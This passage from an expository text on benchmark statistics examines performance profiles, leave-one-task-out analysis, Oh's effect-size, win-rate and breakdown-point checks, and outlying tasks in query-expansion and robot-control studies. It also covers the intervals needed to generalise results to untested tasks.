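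Performance profiles don't always produce a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues, who recommend them for reinforcement learning, found that the curves often cross. On the larger Atari benchmark, the agent IQN seemed better than another agent, Rainbow, at thresholds of at least twice the human score, but worse at lower ones. Anyone who needs a single winner there still has to choose a summary statistic.

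With profiles that measure every method against the best one, as with mean win rates, removing one method can reorder the others. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018), in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, reproduce an example by Gould and Scott with three solvers and five problems. Solver C is within twice the best time on three problems and solver B on two, so C looks better. Removing solver A, the fastest on four of the five problems, puts B ahead, because B is then within twice the best time on all five and C still on three. A profile of gains over one fixed baseline avoids this problem.

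Showing every task also keeps the results paired by task, which separate profiles of each system's scores do not. Suppose the baseline scores 40, 60 and 20 on three tasks and the new method scores 20, 40 and 60. Their score profiles are identical, although the new method lost 20 points on each of two tasks and gained 40 on the third.

### Leaving out one task at a time

A leave-one-task-out table shows how much a summary depends on each task, by recalculating it without that task. Some rows for the twelve-task example are:

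| Task left out | Mean gain | Median gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | +1.4 | 83% |
| +2.4 | −0.11 | +1.3 | 82% |
| +1.3 | −0.01 | +1.5 | 82% |
| +1.1 | +0.01 | +1.5 | 82% |
| −6.0 | +0.65 | +1.5 | 91% |
| −8.0 | +0.84 | +1.5 | 91% |

Dropping the −8.0 task raises the mean to +0.84. Dropping any one of the seven best tasks, including the +2.4 task, makes the mean negative, though none of the seven is unusual. The sign of the mean is unreliable because it changes so easily.

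The table can understate the effect of outliers when there are several. If only the −8.0 task is left out, the mean still includes the −6.0 task. The mean reaches +1.52 only when both are left out.

Many published rankings change fairly little when one test is left out. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranks nine collections of training text by how well language models trained on them do on 11 tests. Whichever test the researchers left out, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original. Three collections in the middle of the ranking had such similar averages that their order depended on the choice of tests.

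A change in rank can also reflect a trivial difference in scores. In *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of image models on ultrasound scans, leaving out one small dataset puts a different model first in one category, by 0.821 to 0.820. The table should therefore give the recalculated scores as well as the ranks.

One task can heavily affect the overall score of even a large benchmark if the summary statistic is sensitive enough to extreme values. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents try to speed up code. The benchmark's overall score is a harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, so a score near zero adds a very large term to the sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one such task made up 33.6% of the sum. Leaving out that task would raise the model's overall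 score by about half.

Researchers can also look for the smallest set of items whose removal changes the result, instead of removing each item in turn. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly, so the reversals they report are certain, although the search may miss others. This is a worst case, and removing the same number of votes at random would be much less likely to change the top model.

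### Oh's three checks

Oh (2026), in *Position*, uses a similar search in a broader study of claims that a model is "state of the art". Oh argues that readers may take this phrase to mean more than the best average score. They may also expect the improvement to be large enough to matter, the model to win on most tasks, and the ranking to survive small changes to the benchmark. For each pair of models, Oh takes the one with the better mean as the winner and applies three checks:

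- **Effect size.** The winner's mean gain over the other model, divided by the standard deviation of its per-task gains, must be above 0.2. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d.
- **Win rate.** The winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Breakdown point.** It must take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to cost the winner its lead. To find this share, Oh removes the tasks most favourable to the winner one at a time until the lead disappears.

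A pair that fails any check counts as fragile. Oh applied the checks to the top 20 models on each of eight leaderboards and to 14 models on two others, which makes 1,702 pairs. The percentages of pairs that failed were:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
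| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena (two categories) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena (several categories) | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena (predicting numbers) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute error) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
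| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

About 52% of all pairs were fragile. The last two rows cover the same models and datasets and differ only in the error measure. Squaring makes an error ten times as large count a hundred times as much, so a single dataset can more easily determine the average.

In the twelve-task example, the new method wins because it has the better mean. Its win rate of 83% passes, but its effect size of 0.03 (0.10 divided by 3.4) fails. Its breakdown point of 8% also fails, because removing one of the twelve tasks, the +2.4 task, reverses the result.

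### Objections to the checks

Oh considers the objection that mean scores are enough for practical decisions, and replies that they help people find good models but do not justify a claim of superiority. Someone who picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its average on MMLU, for example, may get one that is weak at chemistry. This is a good reason to publish the chemistry score, but a weaker reason to want more wins, since a model could win on 56 subjects and still be poor at chemistry. For a company that uses a method on every task, the mean is still the right figure, even when it depends on two or three of them. Oh's reply also depends on an untested assumption about what readers take "state of the art" to mean.

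Another objection is that fragility would disappear if benchmarks had more tasks. Oh replies that tasks in one benchmark often share sources and design, so extra tasks add little independent evidence. To support this, Oh took random subsets of the MMLU subjects and found that 30% of pairs were fragile with seven subjects and 39% with all 57.

That experiment doesn't show much, because the checks measure how the gains vary from task to task. Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty about the mean but not this variation. With four times as many tasks of the same mix, the twelve-task example would have a standard error of about 0.5 points instead of 1.0, but its effect size would still be about 0.03. The effect-size check is also easier to pass by luck on a small benchmark. If two systems were equally good and their gains followed a normal distribution, one of them would pass about half the time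 with twelve independent tasks, but only about one time in seven with 57.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer better evidence for Oh's conclusion. They studied 22 benchmarks of AI agents, each a language model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

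reliability = variance from lasting differences between models / (that variance + variance from error)

Some of the error arises because a model suits certain tasks, and some because it suits a certain scaffold. Adding tasks reduces only the first part. With as few scaffolds as the benchmarks used, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. More varied tasks can still help. When the aim is to rank models across varied kinds of work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The 0.097 limit applies to rankings of models across scaffolds. For complete systems, each with its own scaffold, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings were already reliable, at 0.935 or higher.

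The thresholds are harder to defend. Oh calls them lenient and notes that other researchers recommend a win rate of 75%. Oh also describes an effect size of 0.2 as a gap slightly larger than the variation between tasks, but it is only a fifth of that variation. The 20% threshold for the breakdown point comes from a convention about how much bad data an estimator can tolerate, not how many good tasks a winner can lose.

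Like the win rate, the effect size doesn't show whether an improvement matters. Tiny gains pass all three checks easily if they are almost the same on every task.

Oh tested how much the win-rate threshold matters by lowering it from 60% to 50%. Between 35% and 75% of pairs remained fragile, depending on the leaderboard. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards, which is inconsistent with the paper's tables. On the two leaderboards with eight tasks, the change made no difference because a model must win at least five tasks to pass either threshold.

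Near-ties explain part of the result. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, but only 20% among the top sixty. The top two models differ by 0.0007, and a lead that small will usually have a tiny effect size and disappear when one or two tasks are removed. Oh rightly points out that a narrow lead can still pass if it is consistent, but many of the failures may only mean that the best models are about equally good.

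Oh presents the thresholds as a way to measure the problem and doesn't want journals or conferences to require a pass. The three values are more useful than the pass-or-fail verdicts. An effect size of 0.03 and a breakdown point of one task in twelve would be worrying under any sensible threshold.

### What Oh recommends

Oh's main recommendation is that authors with a narrow or inconsistent lead write that a model "achieves lowest average error" or "ranks first on this benchmark", and give the win rate and effect size alongside. They need to include the numbers because readers may take even "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority. Reviewers should ask whether a paper's language matches its statistics, and leaderboards should show win rates or confidence intervals next to the averages.

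Oh acknowledges that researchers already know about these problems but thinks knowledge alone has changed little. In 2025, the share of abstracts that mentioned "state of the art" ranged from 20% to 41% across six major AI conferences. Authors who write cautiously while others don't may put themselves at a disadvantage, and reviewers often ask for comparisons with the state of the art. Oh therefore wants conferences to put the recommendations into their guidelines and checklists, as medical journals did with CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials.

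### A large mean gain with a median of zero

The opposite pattern to the twelve-task example appears in a study of a skill for AI agents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration*, tested instructions and reference material on adapting plugins to new versions of a software framework. An agent wrote advice on 16 tasks, twice with the skill and twice without, and a language model graded each answer from 0 to 100. The mean score rose from 93.83 to 98.75, a gain of 4.92 points with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 10.86. From best to worst, the per-task gains were:

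+42.5, +15, +12.5, +10, +6.25, +2.5, eight zeros, −5, −5

The median gain is zero and the win rate is 6 out of 16, or 38%. The best task accounts for 54% of the total gain, and without it the mean falls to +2.42. On Oh's checks, the skill passes on effect size (0.43) and on breakdown point, since reversing the result requires removing four tasks, or 25%. It fails only on win rate, which is the only check that the method in the twelve-task example passes.

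The full scores show why the median gain of zero is misleading here. On all eight tasks where the score did not change, the agent scored 100 even without the skill, so it had no room to improve. Of the eight tasks where the score changed, six improved. A harder set of tasks might well have produced a positive median. However, someone whose tasks the agent already handles perfectly can expect no gain from the skill, and the runs that used it consumed 3.87 times as many tokens.

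The breakdown also led to a closer look at the task with the 42.5-point gain. Part of its grade depended on matching the problem to reference cards that came with the skill, so some of the gain came from access to those cards rather than better reasoning. The mean gain also depended on the grader. When Liu and colleagues had two other language models grade the same answers, the mean gain was 10.63 points with one and 6.09 with the other.

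### The limits of breakdowns

Dolan and Moré call it "a gross omission" to leave out a table of results for every task when the test set is small, but they consider such tables overwhelming when it is large. A full table for 20 models on MMLU's 57 subjects would hold 1,140 scores, and few readers would get through it. Burnell and colleagues suggest putting detailed results in supplementary material or online, which leaves room in the paper for a plot and a summary.

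A more serious problem with breakdowns is that readers may read too much into a single task. One of the two losses in the plugin study came from a single answer that scored 90 instead of 100. The task concerned a timer that kept a program from closing, and the grading rules accepted only one kind of repair. In a simplified reconstruction, the agent's repair also worked, provided the surrounding program carried it out. A reader who saw only the −5 might conclude that the skill gives bad advice about timers.

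The result for a single task also comes from less data than the average does. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, has at most ten sessions for each model on each task. It reports the per-task scores but makes claims only about the aggregates, because ten sessions are too few to compare models on a single task.

With enough tasks, some will look remarkable by chance. If a method made no difference on any task and a researcher tested each one separately at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46% with twelve independent tasks and 95% with 57. Burnell and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of comparisons and, where possible, naming the important features before looking at the results. A researcher who predicted that expansion would fail on financial questions has better evidence than one who noticed the failure in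 the table and then explained it.

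## Whether the outlying tasks are noise, faulty tests or real failures

A loss of 8 points on one dataset can have three explanations. It may be chance, perhaps because the test happened to contain many queries that the method handles badly. The test may be faulty, with missing relevance labels or a prompt that describes the wrong task. Or the method may really do worse on that kind of search, in which case the loss would recur on similar tests.

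If the outlying results are noise, more data will reduce the effect of chance, and until then the median and the IQM are less affected by it than the mean. If the test is faulty, researchers should repair it and score both systems again. If the failure is real, the result should reflect its full size, which is a reason to report the mean or U-Risk.

### Chance

Researchers can bootstrap a dataset's queries, as they do runs or tasks, to see how much the result depends on which queries the dataset includes. They should resample the gain on each query, not the two systems' scores separately, because both systems tend to score low on the same queries.

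Suppose the 8.0-point loss in the twelve-task example comes from 300 queries with one relevant document each. On 24 of them, that document fell from first place to below the top ten, and the scores on the rest did not change. The standard error of the loss is about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval for the change in score is roughly −11 to −5. With 50 queries and four such failures, the loss is still 8.0 points, but the interval widens to about −15.5 to −0.5.

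A small average gain can look like a loss on one test set. Diei (2026), in *When Does Query Expansion Help Agent Memory?*, studied software agents that store records of their work, such as commands and error messages, and later search them with ordinary questions. Diei drew eight overlapping stores from one pool of records, used a language model to write 500 test questions for each, and expanded only the questions for which the first search found no close match. Over all 4,000 questions, expansion brought the right record into the top five 140 times when plain search had missed it, and pushed it out 105 times. The net gain of 0.9 percentage points (95% interval +0.1 to +1.7) is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). At these rates, about one store in five would show a loss by chance.

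Results can also vary between runs on the same queries when a language model writes the expansion or an agent attempts the task. A repeated run, such as the second evaluation of SkillEvolver, shows how much they vary.

The largest losses in a table are the most likely to be partly due to bad luck, so they will usually shrink if the test is repeated, an effect called regression to the mean. Grouping queries by their baseline score creates a similar effect. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) grouped web queries by BM25's score and found that older feedback methods gained little, or lost, on queries that BM25 already handled well. Part of that pattern is automatic, because scores can't go above 1 or below 0, so queries that start high have less room to improve and more room to get worse.

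### Faulty labels, prompts and set-ups

Nobody reads every document in a large collection for every query, and evaluators normally count unlabelled documents as irrelevant. A rewritten query that finds a relevant but unlabelled document therefore loses points. Resampling can't reveal this error because it recurs in every sample, so someone has to read the results to find it.

Weller and colleagues examined 30 examples, from three datasets, in which expansion had lowered the score. In two of them, both from a dataset of financial questions, the search had found relevant documents that nobody had labelled. In the other 28, the expansion had added irrelevant words or misleading keywords. Missing labels seem to explain few of the losses, though with only 30 examples the true share could plausibly be as high as 22%.

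Diei's test is stricter and counts only the exact record that inspired a question as correct. A neighbouring record from the same job may answer the question equally well, and Diei notes that the rule could penalise expansion more than plain search.

A prompt can also be wrong for only one dataset. In ArguAna, part of BEIR, the task is to find the best counter-argument to a given argument, so a prompt to judge whether a document answers the query describes the wrong task. Jedidi (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs*, had a language model grade search results and rewrote the standard grading prompt for ArguAna.

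Some scores are so low that a faulty set-up seems more likely than a real failure. In *Route Me If You Can*, Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested programs that choose between a query and several rewrites of it. With one neural search model, a family of these selectors averaged 0.017 on web queries, compared with 0.586 for the original queries. Rewrites that drift from the original meaning rarely ruin almost every query, so I would want to see the selected queries before counting this as a failure of the method.

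Researchers who find a fault should check every task for it. If they checked only the tasks with large losses, they would remove the errors that make the new method look worse and keep those that make it look better.

### How a query drifts

Drift is a real failure, and its mechanism is fairly well understood. RM3, the form of pseudo-relevance feedback described earlier, gives each word a new weight:

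new weight = (1 − α) × share of the query + α × share of the feedback documents

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the search engine gives the feedback. Documents that matched the query better count for more.

In the copper-mines example, suppose α is 0.5 and the words that the system keeps from the feedback documents are 30% "copper", 30% "mines" and 40% "Chile". The weights of "copper" and "mines" each fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and "Chile" enters with 0.2. Suppose also that the report on Zambia scores 6 points for each original word and none for "Chile", while a page on Chilean industry scores 4 for each original word and 10 for "Chile". The report leads by 6 to 4 before expansion but trails by 4.8 to 5.2 afterwards.

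If irrelevant feedback documents cause the harm, removing them should prevent it. Jedidi tested this on 13 BEIR datasets with a dense retriever, a search model that compares queries and documents as numerical vectors. Feedback from the first eight results lowered the mean nDCG@20 (the same measure over twenty results) from 40.4 to 36.7 points, with lower scores on 12 of the 13 datasets. Jedidi then had a language model grade the first ten results and used only those with the highest grade as feedback. The mean rose to 42.5, and only two datasets had lower scores than with no feedback. Compared with no feedback, the SciFact score was 9.0 points lower with the ungraded results and 4.5 points higher with the top-graded ones.

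A language model that reads the first search results before rewriting the query can drift in the same way. In an example from Tu and colleagues, the first search for "definition of dignity for kids" returned a passage about kinds of respect but missed the dictionary entry that answers the question. The untrained model then wrote a new query about types of respect. After training that rewarded better search results, the model wrote a definition of dignity instead. That definition almost exactly matches the missing dictionary entry, so the model may have recalled it from memory rather than made better use of the passage.

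When a model writes without seeing any search results, problems often arise because it doesn't know something. Abe and colleagues tested Query2Doc, which adds a model-written answer to the query. When asked who or what something is, the model usually gives a name. Search engines give names a lot of weight, so a wrong name brings in documents about the wrong subject. On a large set of web queries, Query2Doc raised BM25's score by 4.0 points when the model could answer the question and lowered it by 1.1 when it could not. Scores on "how" questions, which seldom need a name, improved even when the model lacked the answer. But on biomedical questions, BM25 gained about as much whether or not the model knew the answer.

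When a query is ambiguous, the model tends to write about its best-known meaning. Abe and colleagues took queries with at least four meanings and ranked the meanings by Wikipedia page views. Expansion generally helped, or did no harm, when the searcher wanted a popular meaning, but was less effective for rarer ones. With one dense retriever, Query2Doc reduced the share of relevant documents in the first hundred results by 25.5 points on highly ambiguous queries and by 17.0 points on less ambiguous ones.

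### Which searches expansion harms

The broadest early study, now mainly of historical interest, was by Weller and colleagues in 2023. They tested 11 ways of expanding queries or documents on 12 datasets with 24 search models, mostly using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the text. Expansion usually helped weak search models and harmed strong ones. For example, one technique, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical document that answers the query. On web queries from 2019, it raised a weak model's score from 38.4 to 57.2 and lowered a strong model's score from 71.7 to 67.7.

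The exceptions included very long queries, which often benefited from expansion even with strong models, and Quora, where expansion almost always hurt results. Chain-of-thought expansion, in which the language model reasons step by step before answering, lowered the scores of all three search models tested on Quora by more than 30 points. With 10,000 queries, chance cannot explain a drop that large. Much of it probably occurred because the task is to find duplicates of a short question, and a passage of reasoning looks nothing like a short question.

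Tu and colleagues tested both techniques on six BEIR datasets with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the gains in nDCG@10 points with BM25 and with E5, a dense retriever:

| Dataset | HyDE, BM25 | Chain of thought, BM25 | HyDE, E5 | Chain of thought, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | −2.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| DBPedia (entities) | +1.2 | +3.3 | −2.1 | −4.4 |
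| FiQA (financial questions) | −5.6 | −2.8 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| SCIDOCS (citations) | −3.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −2.3 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.9 |
| TREC-COVID | +5.1 | +8.7 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| Mean gain | −1.2 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| Median gain | −2.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| Win rate | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

HyDE lowers BM25's mean score from 0.379 to 0.368, although it helps on two datasets. The median change is worse than the mean change because the mean includes a gain on the COVID-19 dataset that partly offsets the losses elsewhere. Chain-of-thought expansion raises BM25's mean to 0.396, but the COVID-19 dataset accounts for 8.7 of the 10.0 points gained in total. Without that dataset, the mean gain is only 0.3 points. With E5, chain-of-thought expansion has its worst result on the same dataset.

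HyDE's loss on financial questions is more consistent. It recurs with E5 and with a third search model, BGE, where it is 1.5 points. This suggests a real weakness of HyDE, though in Jedidi's study HyDE improved BM25 on all 13 datasets, including the four where it lowered scores in Tu and colleagues' table. The gains were 3.2 points on financial questions and 12.0 on ArguAna.

Jedidi used a larger language model (Qwen3-14B) than Tu and colleagues did, and scored the first twenty results instead of the first ten. Tu and colleagues added ten generated texts to the original query, and these could easily outweigh a short query, whereas Jedidi averaged eight generated documents and gave the original query more weight than that average. No experiment changes only one of these factors, so the cause is uncertain. But a loss can be real for one implementation of HyDE without being true of HyDE in general.

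Training can also reduce the losses. Tu and colleagues' own method trains a language model to write effective search queries even when some of the feedback is irrelevant. It improved the average score on all six datasets with BM25, E5 and BGE, although some of the gains with the dense retrievers were tiny.

### Robot tasks that failed in separately trained models

*Utility-WAM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, gives unusually good evidence that a few large losses were real. It covers robot-control models that can generate a short video of what may happen next and use it to choose their movements. The researchers ran one model with and without the video on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, with 200 attempts at each.

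Using the video lowered average success by 0.8 percentage points, and the median change was zero. But success fell by 54 points at pressing a stapler and by 34 at placing a can in a basket. The other 48 tasks gained 1.0 point on average, and none lost more than 2.5.

The choice of attempts can't explain the two large losses, because both versions started from the same 200 arrangements of objects with the same random seeds. The standard error of the 54-point loss is also at most about 6 points. A loss of 2.5 points is only five attempts out of 200, so many of the other 19 losses may be noise.

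An accident of training could still be to blame. To check this, Zhang and colleagues examined published results for two variants of an earlier model, FAST-WAM. Another team had trained these variants separately, and both generate video. The changes in success, each relative to a version without video, were:

| | Zhang and colleagues' model | FAST-WAM-Joint | FAST-WAM-IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press stapler | −54.0 | −42.5 | −40.0 |
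| Place can in basket | −34.0 | −33.5 | −37.5 |
| Open microwave | −1.5 | −45.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of 50 tasks | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Median of 50 tasks | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tasks that got worse | 21 | 12 | 17 |

The stapler and basket failures occur in all three models, but the microwave failure occurs in only one. It may be a quirk of that model or its training, but it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3 points by which the model's mean score fell. The model improved on 26 tasks and got worse on only 12, so its median and win count are favourable even though its mean change is negative, much as in the twelve-task example.

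Replication does not rule out a faulty test, because all three models attempted the same simulated tasks. They also share training data and much of their design. But Zhang and colleagues' model must have succeeded in at least 54% of its stapler attempts without the video, so the task is possible. The losses also shrank to 6 and 14 points when the researchers added a small network trained to correct movements that the video had made worse. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain that recovery, because the same two tasks had already stood out in the FAST-WAM results.

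### Whether users can switch the method off

If users in the twelve-task example could recognise the two failures beforehand and switch the method off for those tasks, the losses would become zeros and the mean gain would rise to 15.2/12, or +1.27. The median of +1.4 would then be a good guide to what users can expect. If they can't recognise the failures beforehand, the expected gain remains +0.10.

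An imperfect switch can still raise the mean if it avoids more points of loss than it gives up in gains. If it avoided half of the points lost and gave up a fifth of the points gained, the mean would be +0.43. If it instead gave up half of the points gained, the mean would be +0.05, which is worse than never switching.

Diei's system has a switch of this kind. It expands a question only when the best match from the first search scores below 0.65. Low scores did identify hard questions. In one store, the search found the right record for 61.7% of the questions the system expanded and 75.9% of the others. But expansion does not necessarily help a hard question. The switch did only 0.5 points better than expanding a similar share of questions at random, with an interval from −0.2 to +1.1.

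Expansion helped 5.3% of questions, hurt 4.2% and made no difference to the rest, so a perfect switch between expansion and plain search would have gained only 5.3 points over plain search. A switch based on the size and spread of several match scores beat random choice by 1.1 points and did better in all eight stores. But it was one of seven switches Diei tried, and the result narrowly misses significance after correction for that (p = 0.055).

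Le and colleagues' benchmark offers more room for improvement because a selector can choose from the original query and ten rewrites. It contains 3,757 queries, with rewrites from five language models and results from three search models, or 619,905 outcomes in total. In the main test with BM25, the original queries averaged 0.437 on six BEIR datasets. Using the best single option for each dataset raised the average to 0.503, and choosing the best option for every query would raise it to 0.604.

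The best selector had a language model grade the results of each version. It scored 0.515, only 12% of the way from the best single option to a perfect choice. On web queries, it did worse than the original query 19% of the time. With the two stronger search models, no selector beat the best single option. Finding that option required the test labels, so a user without labels couldn't reliably choose it.

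Some systems try to catch drift during the search instead. V and colleagues run several rewrites, use a slower but more accurate model to grade some of the results against the original query, and give less weight to rewrites whose results score poorly. For a query about the ingredients of Supartz injections, their system gave little weight to a rewrite about what the ingredients were for. On web queries from 2021, five ordinary rewrites lowered the share of relevant documents in the first fifty results from 24.2% to 22.4%, but the weighted version raised it to 29.9%. This is encouraging, but the grading model was trained on MS MARCO, the source of the documents in all four test sets, so it might be worse at recognising drift in unfamiliar material.

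Zhang and colleagues' robot system also has a switch that decides, before each new sequence of movements, whether to generate a video. Adding the switch to the correcting network raised average success from 92.8% to 93.3%, with video used for 24.5% of decisions. But it did not help on the two tasks with the severe failures, where losses were 6.5 and 17.0 points with the switch, compared with 6.0 and 14.0 without it. The researchers trained the switch on examples of the benchmark's own tasks, so its success there is weak evidence that it could recognise a failure on a new task.

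A developer could reasonably guess in advance that long generated answers would be a poor way to search a collection of short questions, but would find it harder to tell when a language model lacks the knowledge to expand a query. Abe and colleagues identified those cases by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, which someone running a search doesn't have.

The most dependable check at present is to label a sample of one's own queries and compare the results with and without the method. With 100 labelled queries and the pattern of failures in the earlier example, an 8-point loss would be about three standard errors from zero, so a user would probably notice it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether to use expansion requires such labels, and that they may not be available. Users without labels have no reliable way yet to avoid the failures, so they can't rely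 on the median as their expected gain.

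## What tested tasks say about untested ones

Users who can't label their own queries have to judge a method by published results on other people's tasks. They treat those tasks as a sample from a wider population that includes their own. Demšar stresses that the size of this sample is the number of tasks, not the number of queries. VTAB, an image classification benchmark, has 19 tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test items each, according to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). A claim about a twentieth task based on VTAB therefore has a sample size of 19, however many items each task contains.

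Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the formula for AI agents that attempt each task several times:

variance of the mean = (variance between tasks + average variance from chance within a task) / number of tasks

More attempts at each task reduce only the second term in the brackets. In their simulated example, an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the standard error of its success rate is 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks would give 0.025, about a third as much. With unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks, the correct standard error would still be about 0.071.

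Adding queries to the tested datasets can reduce the uncertainty in the mean gain much less than adding tasks. Suppose each gain in the twelve-task example has a standard error of 1 point because its dataset has a limited number of queries. Unlimited queries would lower the standard error of the mean gain from 0.98 to 0.93 points, while testing twelve more tasks of the same kind would lower it to 0.69.

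The variation between tasks matters only if the claim extends beyond the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on a benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) finds that intervals pooling every run of every coding problem were about half as wide as a claim about new problems requires, and about twice as wide as a claim about the benchmark itself requires.

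### Why the sign of a new gain needs an assumption

Testing on more tasks helps predict gains on new tasks only if the new tasks resemble the tested ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Skill Add Value?* that data on tested tasks cannot show whether the gain on a new task is positive or negative without some assumption of resemblance. They study skills for AI agents, but the argument applies to any method.

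If an agent succeeds on a new task half the time without a skill, the skill could raise that rate to three quarters or lower it to one quarter. Both outcomes are compatible with any set of results on the tested tasks. A prediction based only on those results would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. This is true even if the skill helped on all of a thousand tested tasks.

The proof is no reason to give up on transfer claims, since people generalise from samples all the time. But each claim needs an assumption that the results can't establish, and authors should state it. The usual assumption is that the tested tasks and the new task are random draws from the same population. Benchmark builders rarely draw tasks at random, and mostly collect existing datasets that are easy to score.

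Xu and colleagues assume instead that similar tasks have similar gains:

|gain on task A − gain on task B| ≤ L × (distance between A and B) + ε

They calculate the distance between tasks from the tasks' text. L limits how fast gains can diverge as tasks become less alike, and ε allows for differences that the text doesn't capture. For example, a calculator skill may help an agent convert a medical quantity to other units but not help it define the same quantity. The error in a predicted gain comes from the distance to the nearest tested tasks, ε, and chance in the tested results. Repeating the tests reduces only the error from chance.

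The resulting guarantee is too loose to be useful with only a few tasks and runs. With six similar tasks and one run of each, the allowance for chance alone is at least 1.1, but a gain in success rate can't exceed 1. In experiments across five benchmarks and three agents, Xu and colleagues used a skill only where it had helped on similar tasks. This still raised success by an average of 4.3 percentage points over using it equally often at random. About 3.7 points came from picking the right groups of tasks and only 0.6 from picking the right tasks within a group. Past gains were therefore a fair guide to the kinds of task a skill helps with, but mostly a poor guide to individual tasks. The predictions drew on other tasks from the same group, so the experiments don't show how well gains carry over to a new kind of task.

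Adding more kinds of task to a benchmark doesn't remove the need for an assumption about untested tasks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that extra domains broaden what a result covers but don't show how far the result extends beyond those domains.

### Intervals for the twelve gains

Suppose, then, that the twelve tasks are independent random draws from the population that a new user's task will come from. The intervals are:

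| Summary | Estimate | Interval | Confidence | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | +0.10 | −2.05 to +2.25 | 95% | Sample means follow a bell curve |
| Median gain | +1.4 | +0.6 to +1.9 | 96% | None |
| Win rate | 83% | 52% to 98% | 95% | None |

The interval for the mean extends 2.20 standard errors in each direction, the t-distribution multiplier for twelve results. It includes both a worthwhile gain and a serious loss.

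Its bell-curve assumption is doubtful when a few tasks have very large losses. If one task in six fails in the population, as in the sample, 11% of samples of twelve will contain no failures. Such a sample would give an interval of roughly +1.2 to +1.9, far above the true mean of +0.10, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean at most 89% of the time. Bootstrapping the tasks, as Shchur and colleagues did for fev-bench, drops the bell-curve assumption and gives about −2.0 to +1.6. But resampling can't produce a failure that the sample lacks, so the bootstrap interval would miss the true mean on the same 11% of samples.

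By the coin-toss argument given earlier, the 96% confidence interval for the median runs from the third-worst gain to the third-best. For 99% confidence, it has to run from the second-worst to the second-best, or −6.0 to +2.1. The median looks precise at 96% partly because that interval stops just short of the failures.

The win rate's limits of 52% and 98% form a Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true win rate were 52%, ten or more wins out of twelve would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98%, ten or fewer would occur just as rarely.

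The same calculation puts the failure rate anywhere between 2% and 48%. This matters a great deal for the mean. If failures cost 7.0 points on average and the other tasks gain 1.52, then

mean gain = 1.52 − 8.52 × failure rate

The mean gain is positive when fewer than 17.8% of tasks fail, and 16.7% failed in the sample. Across the interval for the failure rate, the mean gain would range from about +1.3 to −2.6. Most of the uncertainty about whether the method helps on average comes from uncertainty about how often it fails, and twelve tasks with two failures are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even twelve wins out of twelve would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

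### A forecast for one new task

A user with a single document collection needs a forecast of one gain, which is much less certain than the average. The standard formula uses the standard deviation of the gains instead of the standard error of their mean:

0.10 ± 2.20 × 3.38 × √(1 + 1/12) = −7.6 to +7.8

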